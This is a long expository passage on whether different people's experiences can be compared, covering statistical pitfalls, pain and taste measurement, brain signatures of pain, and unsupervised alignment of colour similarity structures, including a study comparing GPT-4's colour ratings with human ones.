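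Measurement error also lowers correlations. A measure's reliability, in the statistical sense, is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences rather than error. Researchers often estimate it by testing the same people twice. If the errors in two measures are independent, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

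If a questionnaire and a bodily measure have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, their scores would correlate at only about √(0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.75, even if both depended on exactly the same quantity. A researcher who required a correlation of 0.9 before accepting that they measured the same thing would wrongly reject the pair.

We can run the formula backwards to correct for error. An observed correlation of 0.6 with these reliabilities implies a true correlation of 0.6/0.75, or 0.8. But the correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimates. If we had estimated them at 0.5 and 0.6, the corrected correlation would be 1.1, which is impossible. The correction also assumes that the errors are independent. If Ana fills in two questionnaires in the same bad mood, her mood may raise both scores and make the measures seem to agree more than they do.

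### Why finding no difference is not enough

A small or noisy study will usually find no statistically significant difference between two sets of measurements, even if there is one. Researchers often mistakenly conclude from such a result that the measurements are the same.

Suppose Ana and Ben each rate the same heat on ten occasions. Ana's average is 6 and Ben's is 6.5, and each person's ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, which is roughly the range of values that fit the data, runs from −1.4 to 2.4. The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant, but it also includes differences of more than two points.

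Likelihood ratios show how weak this evidence is. If there is no real difference, a standard test will find none 95% of the time. If there is a real difference of one point, a test with so few ratings will miss it about 82% of the time. Finding no difference is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely (0.95/0.82) when there is none as when there is a one-point difference, which hardly changes the odds. With a study large enough to miss a one-point difference only 5% of the time, the ratio would be 19.

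Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting data, we choose the largest difference we are willing to ignore, such as one point. We then test two hypotheses: that Ben's true average is at least one point higher than Ana's, and that it is at least one point lower. We conclude that the averages are equivalent only if we can reject both. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −1 and 1. Drug regulators use the same method to decide whether a generic drug delivers close enough to the same dose as the original.

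With ten ratings each, the 90% interval runs from −1.1 to 2.1, so Ana and Ben fail the test. If they gave 200 ratings each and the averages stayed the same, the interval would run from 0.2 to 0.8, and they would pass. The 95% interval would also exclude zero, so the difference between them would be real but small enough to ignore.

Equivalence testing doesn't determine how much difference to ignore, so we need a reason for the limit we choose, such as how much Ana's own average varies from week to week. Passing the test shows only that two averages are close, which is one match in one aspect.

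### Rivals that predict the same matches

More or better measurements help only if the two hypotheses predict different results. Suppose each aspect has a hit rate of 0.95 and a close rival predicts a match with a probability of 0.94. We would then need about 12,300 independent aspects to go from odds of 1 to 1,000 to odds of 99 to 1. If the rival also predicts a match with a probability of 0.95, matches and mismatches both have a likelihood ratio of 1, so no number of them would change the odds.

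Identical twins normally have the same versions at all the loci in a standard DNA profile, so testing more of those loci won't tell us which twin left the blood. Similarly, more colour matches of the same kind won't tell us whether a person's reds and greens have been swapped since birth.

A rival hypothesis that predicts all the same matches limits how confident we can become in sameness, even if the rival is very improbable at the start. Prior odds of 1 to 1,000 give sameness one part of the probability and its rivals a thousand. If one of those thousand parts belongs to a rival that predicts all the same matches, enough evidence could eliminate the other 999, but the odds would then stay at 1 to 1. To reach 99 to 1, we would need either an observation about which the two hypotheses disagree, or a reason to think from the start that sameness is at least 99 times as probable as that rival.

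## Comparing reports and bodily signals: words, taste and pain

The simplest way to compare two people's experiences is to ask them both to describe what they feel. Their answers may agree because they feel the same thing, or only because they use the same words for different feelings. Their answers may also differ because each person described a different part of the same experience.

### What people mean by "consciousness"

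Between 2008 and 2018, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, informally interviewed about thirty people, mostly academics in cognitive science, mathematics or AI, about what they meant by "consciousness". He first asked whether they were conscious, and nearly all said they were and that they could just tell. Then he asked them to attend to whatever they were detecting and describe it. If someone answered "awareness" or "experience", he asked them to describe its structure in enough detail that somebody could in principle check whether another mind had it.

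Critch, who kept few notes and was reporting from memory, lists 17 different answers. A few people described the mind looking at its own thoughts. Others described knowing where their limbs were, feeling that words have meanings, being awake, or finding some sensations good and others bad. One described the sense of balance that you lose when you are dizzy. More than 80% seemed surprised when he told them what the others had said. He concluded that people use the word "consciousness" for many different mental processes, and that the main thing these processes have in common is that people value them.

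Several commenters objected that Critch's questions had ruled out the meaning that people share. If you ask people to describe a refrigerator by its moving parts, one may talk about the compressor and another about the door, but they still mean the same appliance. The obvious definition of "consciousness" is that there is something it is like to be you, and Critch had steered people away from such answers. He replied that consciousness is a process in the brain, and that people could have turned out to be describing the same process but did not.

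The commenters seem to be right about the word, since people can mean the same thing by it and still disagree about how that thing works. The interviews are also poor evidence about whether the experiences were alike. Almost everyone said "I am conscious", but they would have said that whatever their experience was like, so the coincidence rate was close to 1. Their descriptions rarely matched, but two people with identical experiences could easily have described different parts of them, so the hit rate was low.

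### When agreement between witnesses is evidence

Scott Alexander describes a more informative kind of agreement in *Can People Be Honestly Wrong About Their Own Experiences?*. Suppose everyone who takes a certain drug says time is moving more slowly, even people who have never heard of this effect. They could hardly all have invented the same lie, so Alexander infers that some experience is causing their reports.

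The inference depends on the reports being independent and unprompted. Suppose that 80% of people would mention slow time if the drug produced that experience, and only 5% would mention it otherwise. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of 16, and three independent reports multiply the odds by 4,096. But if all three people had read beforehand that the drug slows time, perhaps 60% would say so even if it didn't. Three reports would then multiply the odds by only about 2.4. Asking "Did time slow down?" could weaken the evidence in the same way, because it suggests the answer.

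These figures and Alexander's case are invented, but they show why three people volunteering the same odd remark can be stronger evidence than thirty people answering "yes" to Critch's first question.

Even if people's reports agreed perfectly, we still wouldn't know what they had experienced. Alexander links to a study suggesting that people in such cases experience events at normal speed but later remember them as having lasted longer. They would give the same description if the events had seemed longer as they happened. To distinguish these possibilities, we would need something other than a later description, such as a signal people give during the experience.

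Alexander also has doubts about his own view that people can't be honestly wrong about what they are experiencing. He retells a story from the writer Sam Harris about a woman who told a Tibetan teacher that she hadn't had a thought for over a week. The teacher asked her to tell him when the next one came, and within about half a minute it was clear that she had been thinking all along without noticing. Alexander considers the reply that her thoughts weren't conscious until she attended to them. But if she was mistaken, other meditators could make the same mistake, and their reports would agree even though none of them had stopped thinking.

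### Why two eights can differ

Numerical ratings have the same problem as words, although they look more precise. Pain scales often run from 0 for "no pain" to 10 for "the worst pain imaginable". Ana, who has had kidney stones, can probably imagine a worse pain than Ben, who has never had anything worse than a sprained ankle. If both rate a burn 8, Ana's may hurt much more, because they are comparing their burns to different worst pains.

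Linda Bartoshuk, an American psychologist who studies taste, compared the labels on such scales to marks on an elastic ruler. "Very strong" is always further along than "strong", but the whole ruler stretches or shrinks to fit what someone is rating. A very strong smell of roses is much weaker than a very strong headache. The ruler also stretches to fit the person. If some people experience more intense tastes than others, they will use "very strong" for a more intense taste, so groups that taste food quite differently may give it the same rating.

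Her solution was to have people compare tastes with something unrelated to taste, such as the loudness of a tone. The method is called magnitude matching, and it works like this:

1. Each person tastes several solutions and hears several tones, and rates the intensity of both on a single scale.
2. The researcher multiplies all of a person's ratings by whatever number brings their ratings of the tones to a fixed value.
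3. The researcher compares the adjusted taste ratings.

Suppose Ana rates the strength of a tone 10 and a cola 20, while Ben rates both 30. Ben's rating of the cola is higher, but he gives high numbers to everything. If we divide his ratings by three, his tone rating matches Ana's and his cola rating falls to 10, half of hers. Relative to the tone, the cola is twice as strong for Ana as for Ben.

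Bartoshuk used the method to compare people who hardly taste a chemical called PROP with people who find it intensely bitter, whom she named supertasters. Supertasters matched tastes to louder sounds than the other group did. Ordinary labelled scales had made this difference look smaller than it was. Such scales can even reverse a difference. If a food tastes a little stronger to supertasters, but their idea of a "very strong" taste is much stronger, they will rate the food lower than other people do.

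Genetic evidence also supports these differences, and it doesn't depend on how people use numbers. Variants of one taste-receptor gene, TAS2R38, account for much of the variation in people's sensitivity to PROP and similar chemicals. A genetic test can't show how bitter PROP seems to someone, but if people differed only in how they talk, it would be a strange coincidence for the gene to predict their ratings.

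Magnitude matching assumes that the standard doesn't vary with taste. Individuals can hear the tone differently, as long as supertasters and other people hear it equally loudly on average. With a hundred people in each group, individual differences in hearing should mostly cancel out. With only Ana and Ben, they don't, so the cola may taste stronger to Ana, or the tone may sound quieter to her.

If tones sounded twice as loud and cola tasted twice as sweet to supertasters, they would match the cola to the same tone as everyone else. Researchers can test for this by using other standards, such as the brightness of a light. But if every sensation were twice as intense for some people, their matches would be the same as other people's whichever standard researchers used.

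### Testing whether groups use a questionnaire alike

When researchers ask several questions about the same thing, they can test whether two groups answer them in the same way. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. They assume that each answer depends on an underlying quantity, called a factor:

x = τ + λξ + ε

Here x is a person's answer to one question and ξ is the level of the factor, such as the intensity of the person's pain. The loading, λ, is how many points the answer rises for each unit of the factor. The intercept, τ, is the expected answer when the factor is zero, and ε is random error. Each question has its own loading and intercept.

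There are three main levels of invariance, and each one requires everything in the levels above it:

| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions depend on which factors | Whether the answers have the same general pattern |
| Metric | The loadings | Changes in the factor, and how it relates to other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts | The groups' average levels of the factor |

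Suppose we ask office workers and night-shift workers how badly pain disturbs their sleep. For office workers, the intercept is 1 and the loading is 1, so a pain of 4 gives an answer of 5. Night-shift workers sleep badly anyway, so their intercept is 3. Their loading is also 1, so the same pain gives an answer of 7. If we compared the averages, we would wrongly conclude that night-shift workers were in more pain. But if a drug reduces the pain from 4 to 2, both groups' answers fall by two points, so we can still compare how well the drug works.

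If the night-shift workers also had a loading of 0.5, the drug would lower their answer by only one point, and even that comparison would be wrong. The questions would still be about pain in both groups, but one point would correspond to a different amount of pain in each group.

Researchers can detect this kind of problem because night-shift workers' answers about sleep are unusual compared with their other answers, but they can't detect a difference that affects every question equally. Suppose the same burns hurt one group twice as much as another, but that group gives half as many points for each unit of pain. Their answers will be (λ/2) × 2ξ = λξ, the same as the other group's. The questionnaire will pass at all three levels, and researchers will conclude that both groups feel the same amount of pain.

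So passing the test is necessary for comparing how much two groups feel, but not sufficient. It rules out a common and important error, in which certain questions mean different things to different groups. To rule out a difference in the whole scale, we need evidence from outside the questionnaire, and the brain is an obvious place to look.

### A brain pattern that follows pain

In *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013) looked for a pattern of brain activity that would show how much pain a person was in. They ran four studies with a total of 114 healthy people, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow.

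In the first study, 20 people felt heat on the forearm at four levels, from harmless warmth to strong pain, and rated it. A computer program calculated a weight for the activity in each small volume of the brain to predict the ratings. This set of weights is the signature. To apply it to a new scan, the researchers multiply the activity in each volume by its weight and add up the results. They tested it by predicting each person's ratings from a signature trained only on the other 19. The predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the ratings and were off by about one point on a nine-point scale.

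The other studies applied the signature to new people. In the third, 40 people whose partners had recently left them also looked at photographs of the ex-partner and of a friend. The table gives the main results. Sensitivity is the share of cases of the first kind in which the signature was above a threshold, and specificity is the share of cases of the second kind in which it was below. In the forced-choice test, the researchers compared two scans of the same person and guessed that the person was in more pain during the scan with the stronger signature.

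| Comparison | Sensitivity | Specificity | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painful heat and warmth (second study) | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Painful heat and warmth (third study) | 85% | 78% | 93% |
| Painful heat and the ex-partner's photograph | 85% | 73% | 95% |
| Photographs of the ex-partner and the friend | 27% | 88% | 56% |

The figures for the second study probably overstate the signature's accuracy slightly, because the researchers used a different scanner and chose a new threshold to suit the new data. Taken at face value, the signature is about 13 times as likely to exceed the threshold during painful heat as during warmth (0.93/0.07), but only about three times as likely as when participants look at the ex-partner (0.85/0.27).

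The signature reflected more than temperature. In the second study, it predicted how much pain people reported even after the researchers controlled for temperature. In the fourth, the opioid painkiller remifentanil reduced the signature response by 53%, whether or not people knew they were getting the drug. But the signature also distinguished strong harmless warmth from mild warmth, so it partly reflects the intensity of any sensation on the skin.

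Later tests found that the signature responds to a wide range of pains and also to some things that aren't pain. According to *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation*, the signature identified the more unpleasant condition in 87% to 100% of people when researchers caused pain or discomfort in the stomach, rectum or gullet. Harrison, Hayen and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature against breathlessness*, found that it also responded to breathlessness and to a task in which people touched their thumb to their fingers.

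A burned arm and a painful gullet don't feel the same, so two people whose signatures match may be feeling different kinds of pain. At most, the match suggests that both are in pain of some kind. Breathlessness can also raise the signature, so we would want other evidence before concluding even that.

### The same person twice, or two people once

The forced-choice test works so well because it compares each person only with herself. It makes no difference whether Ana uses the rating scale as Ben does, or whether her brain gives a stronger signal in the scanner. But this also means the test can't show that Ana is in more pain than Ben.

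Han, Ashar and colleagues (2022), in *Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based neurologic pain signature*, combined eight studies with 295 people in total. The signature was very good at predicting when a given person would report more pain than usual, with an effect size of 1.45 standard deviations. It was much less good at predicting which people would report more pain than others, with an effect size of 0.49.

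Noisy scans can't be the main reason for this. When people had about 70 trials each, their signatures had a same-day reliability of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Reliability was 0.74 over five days with 30 trials each, and 0.46 over a month with five trials each. The last figure may be low because of the long gap or the small number of trials. Han and colleagues found that excellent reliability required at least 60 trials.

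*Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception* combined the signature with a second one, and together they explained 25.7% of the variation in ratings of single trials. When the researchers averaged 25 trials at a time, the figure rose to 89.4%. But they had grouped trials with similar ratings, so the averaging removed differences between people along with the noise. The result shows that the signatures rise reliably with reported pain, but not that we could use scans to find out which of two people hurts more.

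Han and colleagues conclude that the signature and the reports vary between people for different reasons, and that the signature can't replace the reports. If Ana and Ben have the same signature but Ana reports more pain, she may feel more pain because of brain activity that the signature leaves out. Or they may feel the same amount of pain but use the numbers differently.

Placebos raise the same question within one person. Han and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which placebo treatments reduced reported pain by 0.66 standard deviations but the signature by only 0.07. If placebos make pain hurt less, the signature misses something that affects how pain feels. If they change only what people say, the reports are wrong. Researchers who treat either measure as the standard are assuming one of these explanations.

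### Newer studies of differences between people

The most direct recent test, *Neural encoding of pain is robust within but unstable between individuals* (Tiemann, Bott and colleagues, 2026), used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The researchers gave 161 people in Munich 80 brief painful laser pulses on the hand, repeated the experiment about four weeks later, and checked the results against data from 111 people in Beijing.

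In Munich, people with a larger P2, a brain wave that peaks about 375 milliseconds after the pulse, tended to report more pain. The best models explained 14% to 17% of the variation between people, and the relationship held when the same people were tested again. In the Beijing data, it explained none of the variation. The patterns that tracked changes in one person's reported pain from pulse to pulse explained only about 8% of the variation in Munich, but they predicted pain in both cities.

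For the second analysis, the researchers subtracted each person's average from her ratings, which removes any habit of giving high or low numbers to everything. That may be part of why these patterns carried over. The two groups also used different scales. In Munich, 0 meant "no pain" and 100 meant the most pain a person could tolerate. In Beijing, 0 meant no sensation, pain began at 4, and 10 was the worst pain imaginable. The Beijing participants were much younger and each completed fewer than half as many trials, so the failure in Beijing doesn't prove that no common pattern exists.

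However, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, combined six fMRI datasets with 1,046 people and found correlations between brain responses and pain sensitivity. These held up across datasets for laser heat, contact heat and mechanical pain. An earlier fMRI study, *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity*, had found that differences in people's pain reports were not reflected in their brain activation. But Zhang and colleagues had far more data than most such studies, and fMRI can detect activity deep in the brain that EEG largely misses. So people's brain responses seem likely to carry some information about who is more sensitive to pain.

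That may still be too little to compare Ana with Ben. If a brain measure explains 16% of the variation between people, its correlation with their pain ratings is 0.4. Assuming both measures follow a normal distribution, if we picked two people at random and guessed that the one with the stronger brain response would report more pain, we would be right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

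Researchers can also compare how well people tell pains apart. This partly avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently, because someone who rates two heats as 2 and 3 may distinguish them as reliably as someone who rates them as 6 and 8. Zhang, Geng and Hu (2025), in *Neural variability reliably encodes interindividual differences in the perception of pain intensity*, used six EEG datasets with 633 people. They found that how much a person's brain activity varied over time was related to how well that person distinguished levels of pain, but found no significant relation for other sensations. This comparison is useful, but two people could distinguish pains equally well even if every pain felt stronger to one of them.

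### Whether rejection hurts like a burn

People say that rejection hurts, and some neuroscientists have argued that rejection and physical pain share a basis in the brain. In *Social rejection shares somatosensory representations with physical pain* (2011), Ethan Kross and colleagues asked people who had recently gone through an unwanted break-up to look at a photograph of their ex-partner and think about being rejected. Doing this activated brain areas that process the sensory side of physical pain, including the secondary somatosensory cortex and part of the insula.

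Three years later, several of the same researchers changed their minds. Woo, Koban and colleagues (2014) analysed data from 60 people, including 40 from the earlier study, in *Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection*. They examined the pattern of activity within those areas as well as whether the areas were active. A region can be equally active in two conditions even when different groups of neurons within it are active.

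They trained one program to recognise painful heat and another to recognise rejection, then tested both on people whose data the programs had not used:

| What the program had to tell apart | Pain program | Rejection program |
|---|---|---|
| Painful heat and warmth | 92% | 59% |
| Ex-partner and friend | 59% | 80% |
| Painful heat and ex-partner | 100% | 88% |

The two scores of 59% were not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Woo and colleagues argue that these results rule out a single process, such as a general alarm at anything upsetting. If both programs were detecting the same alarm, the pain program's failure to respond to rejection would mean that rejection triggered the alarm less strongly than pain did, but the rejection program's failure to respond to pain would mean the opposite.

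The whole-brain programs had an easy task because the researchers had trained them to tell pain and rejection apart. In a harder test, the researchers used many small regions and trained each program either only to distinguish painful heat from warmth or only to distinguish the ex-partner from the friend. In the regions that matter most for pain, a program trained on one task still didn't work on the other. Woo and colleagues attribute the new conclusion to the finer level of analysis, and adding 20 people to the earlier sample doesn't explain it.

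The result is strong evidence that the overlap found in 2011 was too coarse to show that rejection and burns feel alike, but weaker evidence that they have nothing in common. The scores of 59% are consistent with a true accuracy of up to 72%, so some similarity may have gone undetected. In several regions outside the main pain areas, including parts involved in memory and in thinking about other people, a program trained on pain did work on rejection, and one trained on rejection worked on pain.

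Mismatches between brain patterns are also more informative than matches. Each point in an fMRI scan combines the activity of many neurons, so two scans can look alike even when different neurons are active. A reliable difference between scans, however, must reflect a difference in the underlying activity. We still can't tell from the mismatch which part of the experience differs, and some difference was inevitable because participants looked at a face in one condition and felt heat on the arm in the other.

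The participants' own reports would have led to a different answer. They rated how bad they felt on a five-point scale, and the ratings were nearly the same, at 4.07 for the heat and 4.28 for the ex-partner. Of the negative words they used to describe seeing the photograph, about 10% were words such as "painful" and "hurt", and far more were about sadness or anger. The ratings alone would have shown that the two experiences were about equally bad, but not that they were bad in different ways.

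### Sensation without suffering

Even physical pain has parts that can vary separately. It usually has a location, a quality such as burning, and an intensity, and it is also unpleasant. In ordinary experience, intensity and unpleasantness rise and fall together. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* reports that their correlation is typically above 0.9, so asking healthy people to rate both adds little to asking them to rate one.

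In 1997 Pierre Rainville and colleagues in Montreal used hypnosis to separate the unpleasantness of pain from its intensity. People put a hand in painfully hot water while the researchers suggested that it would feel either more or less unpleasant. The suggestions changed how unpleasant the water felt much more than how intense it felt. They also changed activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which is involved in emotion, but not in the primary sensory area for touch.

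Brain damage can separate the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness more completely. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia can say that a pinprick is painful and where it is, but they don't mind it and may even smile. In 1999 Markus Ploner and colleagues described the reverse in a man who had lost the normal sense of pain in his left hand after a stroke. When they used a laser on that hand, he felt something clearly unpleasant that he wanted to avoid, but he couldn't say what it was like or exactly where it was.

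Suppose Ana burns her hand. Someone with asymbolia could feel pain in the same place and at the same intensity, but without her distress. Ploner's patient could share her distress without matching the place or the burning quality of her pain. Krista Hogan said that she had felt the fall but that it didn't hurt, so she may have matched her sister on the place but not on the distress.

Woo and colleagues found no significant correlation between the brain patterns for pain and rejection, even in the anterior cingulate and anterior insula, the areas that researchers most often link to the unpleasantness of pain. These patterns don't fit well with the idea that rejection shares the unpleasantness of a burn and lacks only the burning, although people's ratings do. Unpleasantness may come in several kinds that a single rating of how bad something feels can't distinguish.

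## Comparing whole patterns of similarity: the colour experiments

Someone who rates a pain from 0 to 10 uses a scale that nobody else can inspect, but she can also say how alike two of her experiences are. For example, most people find red more like pink than like green, and they can report this without describing red. Masafumi Oizumi, who studies consciousness at the University of Tokyo, explains in the university's *Is my red your red?* (2025) that his group tries to collect as many of these similarity relations as possible.

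A person's similarity structure is the collection of their similarity judgements for every pair in a set of colours. It is a table like the mileage chart in a road atlas, which gives the distances between towns but doesn't describe the towns.

Relations between colours can reveal differences between people who agree about single colours. *Color Comparisons and Interpersonal Variation* describes two hypothetical people, Wy and Zed, who both judge that light at 500 nanometres is pure green, with no blue or yellow in it. They may still disagree about whether light at 490 or 510 nanometres is greener, perhaps because their eyes have different pigments or different numbers of colour-sensitive cells.

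### Comparing tables with and without labels

Neuroscientists usually compare two such tables using representational similarity analysis. They list the colours in the same order in both tables and correlate the entries, pairing Ana's number for red and pink with Ben's. This assumes that Ana's experience of red things corresponds to Ben's, which is what we wanted to find out.

Suppose Ana and Ben rate how different three colours look, where a higher number means a bigger difference:

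| Pair | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 2 | 4 |
| Orange and green | 3 | 3 |
| Red and green | 4 | 2 |

The correlation is −1, the lowest possible. But if we draw each person's colours as the corners of a triangle, with the ratings as the lengths of the sides, the two triangles are identical. Ben's experience of green things has the same place in his triangle as Ana's experience of orange things in hers. We can't tell from the correlation whether this is the case or whether the relations themselves differ.

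Unsupervised alignment removes the names from the corners and tries to fit one triangle onto the other. There are six ways to pair three corners with three corners, and the lengths of the sides determine how many of them fit:

| Sides of both triangles | Pairings that fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 1 | Each corner joins a different pair of sides |
| 2, 3, 3 | 2 | The two ends of the short side can change places |
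| 3, 3, 3 | 6 | Any corner can go anywhere |

The second and third triangles have symmetries, which are rearrangements that leave all the measured relations unchanged. If Ana's and Ben's triangles both have sides of 2, 3 and 3, we can't tell from the measurements which of the two pairings is right.

Adding colours can remove a symmetry. Suppose red and orange are 2 apart and green is 3 from both, so that swapping red and orange changes none of the distances. We now add yellow, which is 1 from orange, 2.5 from red and 3 from green. Only orange is in both the pair that is 1 apart and the pair that is 2 apart, so we can identify it, and then the other three, from the distances alone. This is a reason to compare large structures. *Principal bundle geometry of qualia* argues that researchers must show that whole structures align before they conclude that two people's structures are equivalent.

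### How the computer finds a pairing

With 93 colours, there are about 10¹⁴⁴ one-to-one pairings, far too many for a computer to try. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, used a method called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which searches for the pairing that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ, added up over all i, j, k and l

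The terms have these meanings:

- Dᵢⱼ is how different Ana finds colours i and j.
- D′ₖₗ is how different Ben finds colours k and l.
- (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² is the penalty for treating Ana's i and j as the counterparts of Ben's k and l. It is zero if the two differences are equal.
- Γᵢₖ is how much of Ana's colour i the method assigns to Ben's colour k, and Γⱼₗ is the same for j and l. Multiplying by both means that a penalty counts only to the extent that the method makes those two assignments.

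The method gives each of Ana's n colours a weight of 1/n and distributes that weight among Ben's colours, so that each of his receives a total of 1/n. It can therefore split a colour among several others, but it can't assign all of Ana's colours to one of Ben's. The sum doesn't directly compare any of Ana's colours with any of Ben's.

Suppose Ana and Ben both give the ratings 2, 3 and 4 to the same pairs of colours. The correct pairing has a sum of zero. If we instead pair Ana's red with Ben's orange and her orange with his red, the rating of 2 still matches, but the 3 is compared with a 4 and the 4 with a 3. Each mismatch has a penalty of 1. The sum counts each pair of colours twice, once in each order, and gives each term a weight of ⅓ × ⅓, so the total is 4/9, or about 0.44.

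The search can get stuck on a pairing that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. To reduce this risk, Kawakita and colleagues ran it 200 times from random starting points. They also added a term that favours splitting colours among several others, and varied its strength. They kept the pairing with the smallest sum, leaving out the added term, and only then put the colour names back to calculate the matching rate, the share of colours paired with themselves.

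There are three possible results. If the sum is small and the matching rate is high, the two structures are alike and people have attached them to the same colours. If the sum is small but the matching rate is low, the structures are alike, but either they are attached to different colours, as in Ana's and Ben's first triangles, or they have a symmetry that the method couldn't resolve. If even the best sum is large, the structures differ.

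### The experiment with 93 colours

Kawakita and colleagues recruited people online and used the answers of 683 native English speakers, 426 with typical colour vision and 257 who were colour-blind. The colour-blind participants reported their own colour blindness, and the researchers checked it with a version of the Ishihara test, in which people try to read numbers made of coloured dots. Most of this group probably had some form of red-green colour blindness.

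In each trial, two coloured discs appeared for a quarter of a second, and the participant rated how different they looked. Typical participants used a scale from 0 to 7. The 93 colours make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. Each typical participant rated only 162 of these pairs, and each colour-blind participant rated only 81. Everyone rated their pairs twice so that the researchers could exclude people whose answers were inconsistent.

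Nobody had rated enough pairs for an individual comparison, so the researchers pooled people into groups of 128, with 75 ratings from each person. This gave each group 9,600 ratings, or about 2.2 per pair. Since the pairs were chosen at random, we would expect about one in nine to have no rating. The researchers filled the gaps by placing the colours as points in a space so that the distances between them predicted the ratings as well as possible. They then aligned the distances of two groups with no members in common. They did this 20 times for each kind of comparison, choosing new people at random each time.

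The table shows how often a colour's best match in the other group was the same colour, and how often the same colour was among the best three or five matches.

| Groups compared | Best match | Best three | Best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind and colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical and colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Expected by chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

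The method could align two groups of typical viewers without the colour names, and it could do the same for two groups of colour-blind viewers, but it could not align a typical group with a colour-blind group. The sum that it minimises was also consistently larger between the two kinds of viewers than within either kind. This suggests that the relations among colours are different for colour-blind people, rather than the same relations attached to different colours.

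The 20 results in each row are less independent than they may seem. There were only 257 colour-blind participants, and each comparison of two colour-blind groups used all but one of them, so the researchers were mostly dividing the same people into different groups.

The task also differed for colour-blind participants, who used a scale from −4 to +4 without a zero and saw the discs in different positions on the screen. These differences can't explain why groups of the same kind aligned so well, but they may have worsened the alignment between typical and colour-blind groups. They are unlikely to be the main reason that alignment failed, because reds and greens were close together in the colour-blind structure, as we would expect from red-green colour blindness, but far apart in the typical one.

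Kawakita and colleagues stress that a successful alignment is necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. They also conjecture that people whose structures don't map exactly onto each other must have different experiences. We can't apply that conjecture directly to the results, because even two random groups of typical viewers matched on only about half the colours. Much of the mismatch must be due to noise in the ratings and the similarity of some of the 93 colours, since the right colour was usually among the three best matches. A fair test of two people would therefore compare their matching rate with the rate at which each person's answers match her own from another day.

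The result is good evidence against some alternatives to the two groups having the same experience. If typical viewers in one group had experienced colours in an order unrelated to the other group's, or had failed to distinguish reds from greens, the alignment would have shown it. But the result is weaker evidence than thousands of independent matches would be. If three dimensions were enough to describe how colours differ, 273 numbers would determine all the distances between 93 colours, so most of the distances would add no new information.

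### When correlated tables don't align

The colour distances from one typical group and one colour-blind group had a correlation of 0.66, which many researchers would consider fairly high, but the alignment paired only one of the 93 colours with itself. It paired 38% of colours with themselves for two typical groups, whose distances had a correlation of 0.88, and 59% for two colour-blind groups, whose distances had a correlation of 0.91.

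Kawakita and colleagues used simulations to show that pairs of structures with similar correlations can easily have very different matching rates. All their simulated pairs had correlations of about 0.7, but the matching rates ranged from almost perfect to no better than chance.

Correlation can be high even when only broad categories agree. Suppose Ana and Ben each compare ten reds and ten blues. Both rate the difference between two shades of the same colour at about 1, and between a red and a blue at about 6. Their ratings vary independently around these averages, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between their tables of ratings will be about 0.96, but we couldn't use the tables to match a particular red of Ana's with the same red of Ben's, or even to tell which group is the reds and which is the blues.

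A structure that is almost symmetrical can also cause an alignment to fail because of a small difference:

| Pair | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 2 | 2 |
| Orange and green | 3 | 3.2 |
| Red and green | 3.2 | 3 |

These tables have a correlation of 0.95, but the pairing that fits perfectly swaps red and orange, so the matching rate is one in three. With the correct pairing, the sum is only about 0.02. A low matching rate therefore doesn't mean that two structures have little in common. Studies should also report the sum for the correct pairing, because it shows how close that pairing came to being the best.

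Both methods also leave out some of what people say. *Quantum-like Qualia hypothesis* points out that how similar people judge two colours to be has repeatedly depended on which colour came first, as Tversky found with countries. The distance between two points is the same in both directions, so a structure made of distances can't record the effect of order. If Ana's judgments depended on order and Ben's didn't, their structures could still align perfectly.

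### GPT-4 and the colour codes

An earlier study, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024), compared people with two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old. The researchers gave the models computer colour codes and asked them to rate the difference between each pair of colours on a scale from 0 to 7. They asked for each rating five times and averaged the answers.

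They also tested two standard ways of calculating the distance between colours. RGB describes a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue light, while LAB is designed to reflect how different colours look to people. This table compares each set of distances with the average ratings of typical viewers:

| Compared with typical viewers | Rank correlation | Colours matched out of 93 | Matching rate |
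|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5 | 5.4% |
| Colour-blind viewers | 0.57 | 7 | 7.5% |

LAB's correlation was almost as high as GPT-4's and higher than GPT-3.5's, but LAB matched only four colours, about as many as RGB. GPT-3.5 matched eleven, and its mistakes usually paired a colour with a similar one. A correlation of 0.7 could therefore come from a close match or from a simple formula that mismatches most colours.

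The comparison may be a little unfair to LAB. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the distances, while the alignment also depends on their sizes. If people give a 7 to every pair beyond a certain difference, but LAB's distances keep increasing, the order may hardly change while the alignment gets worse.

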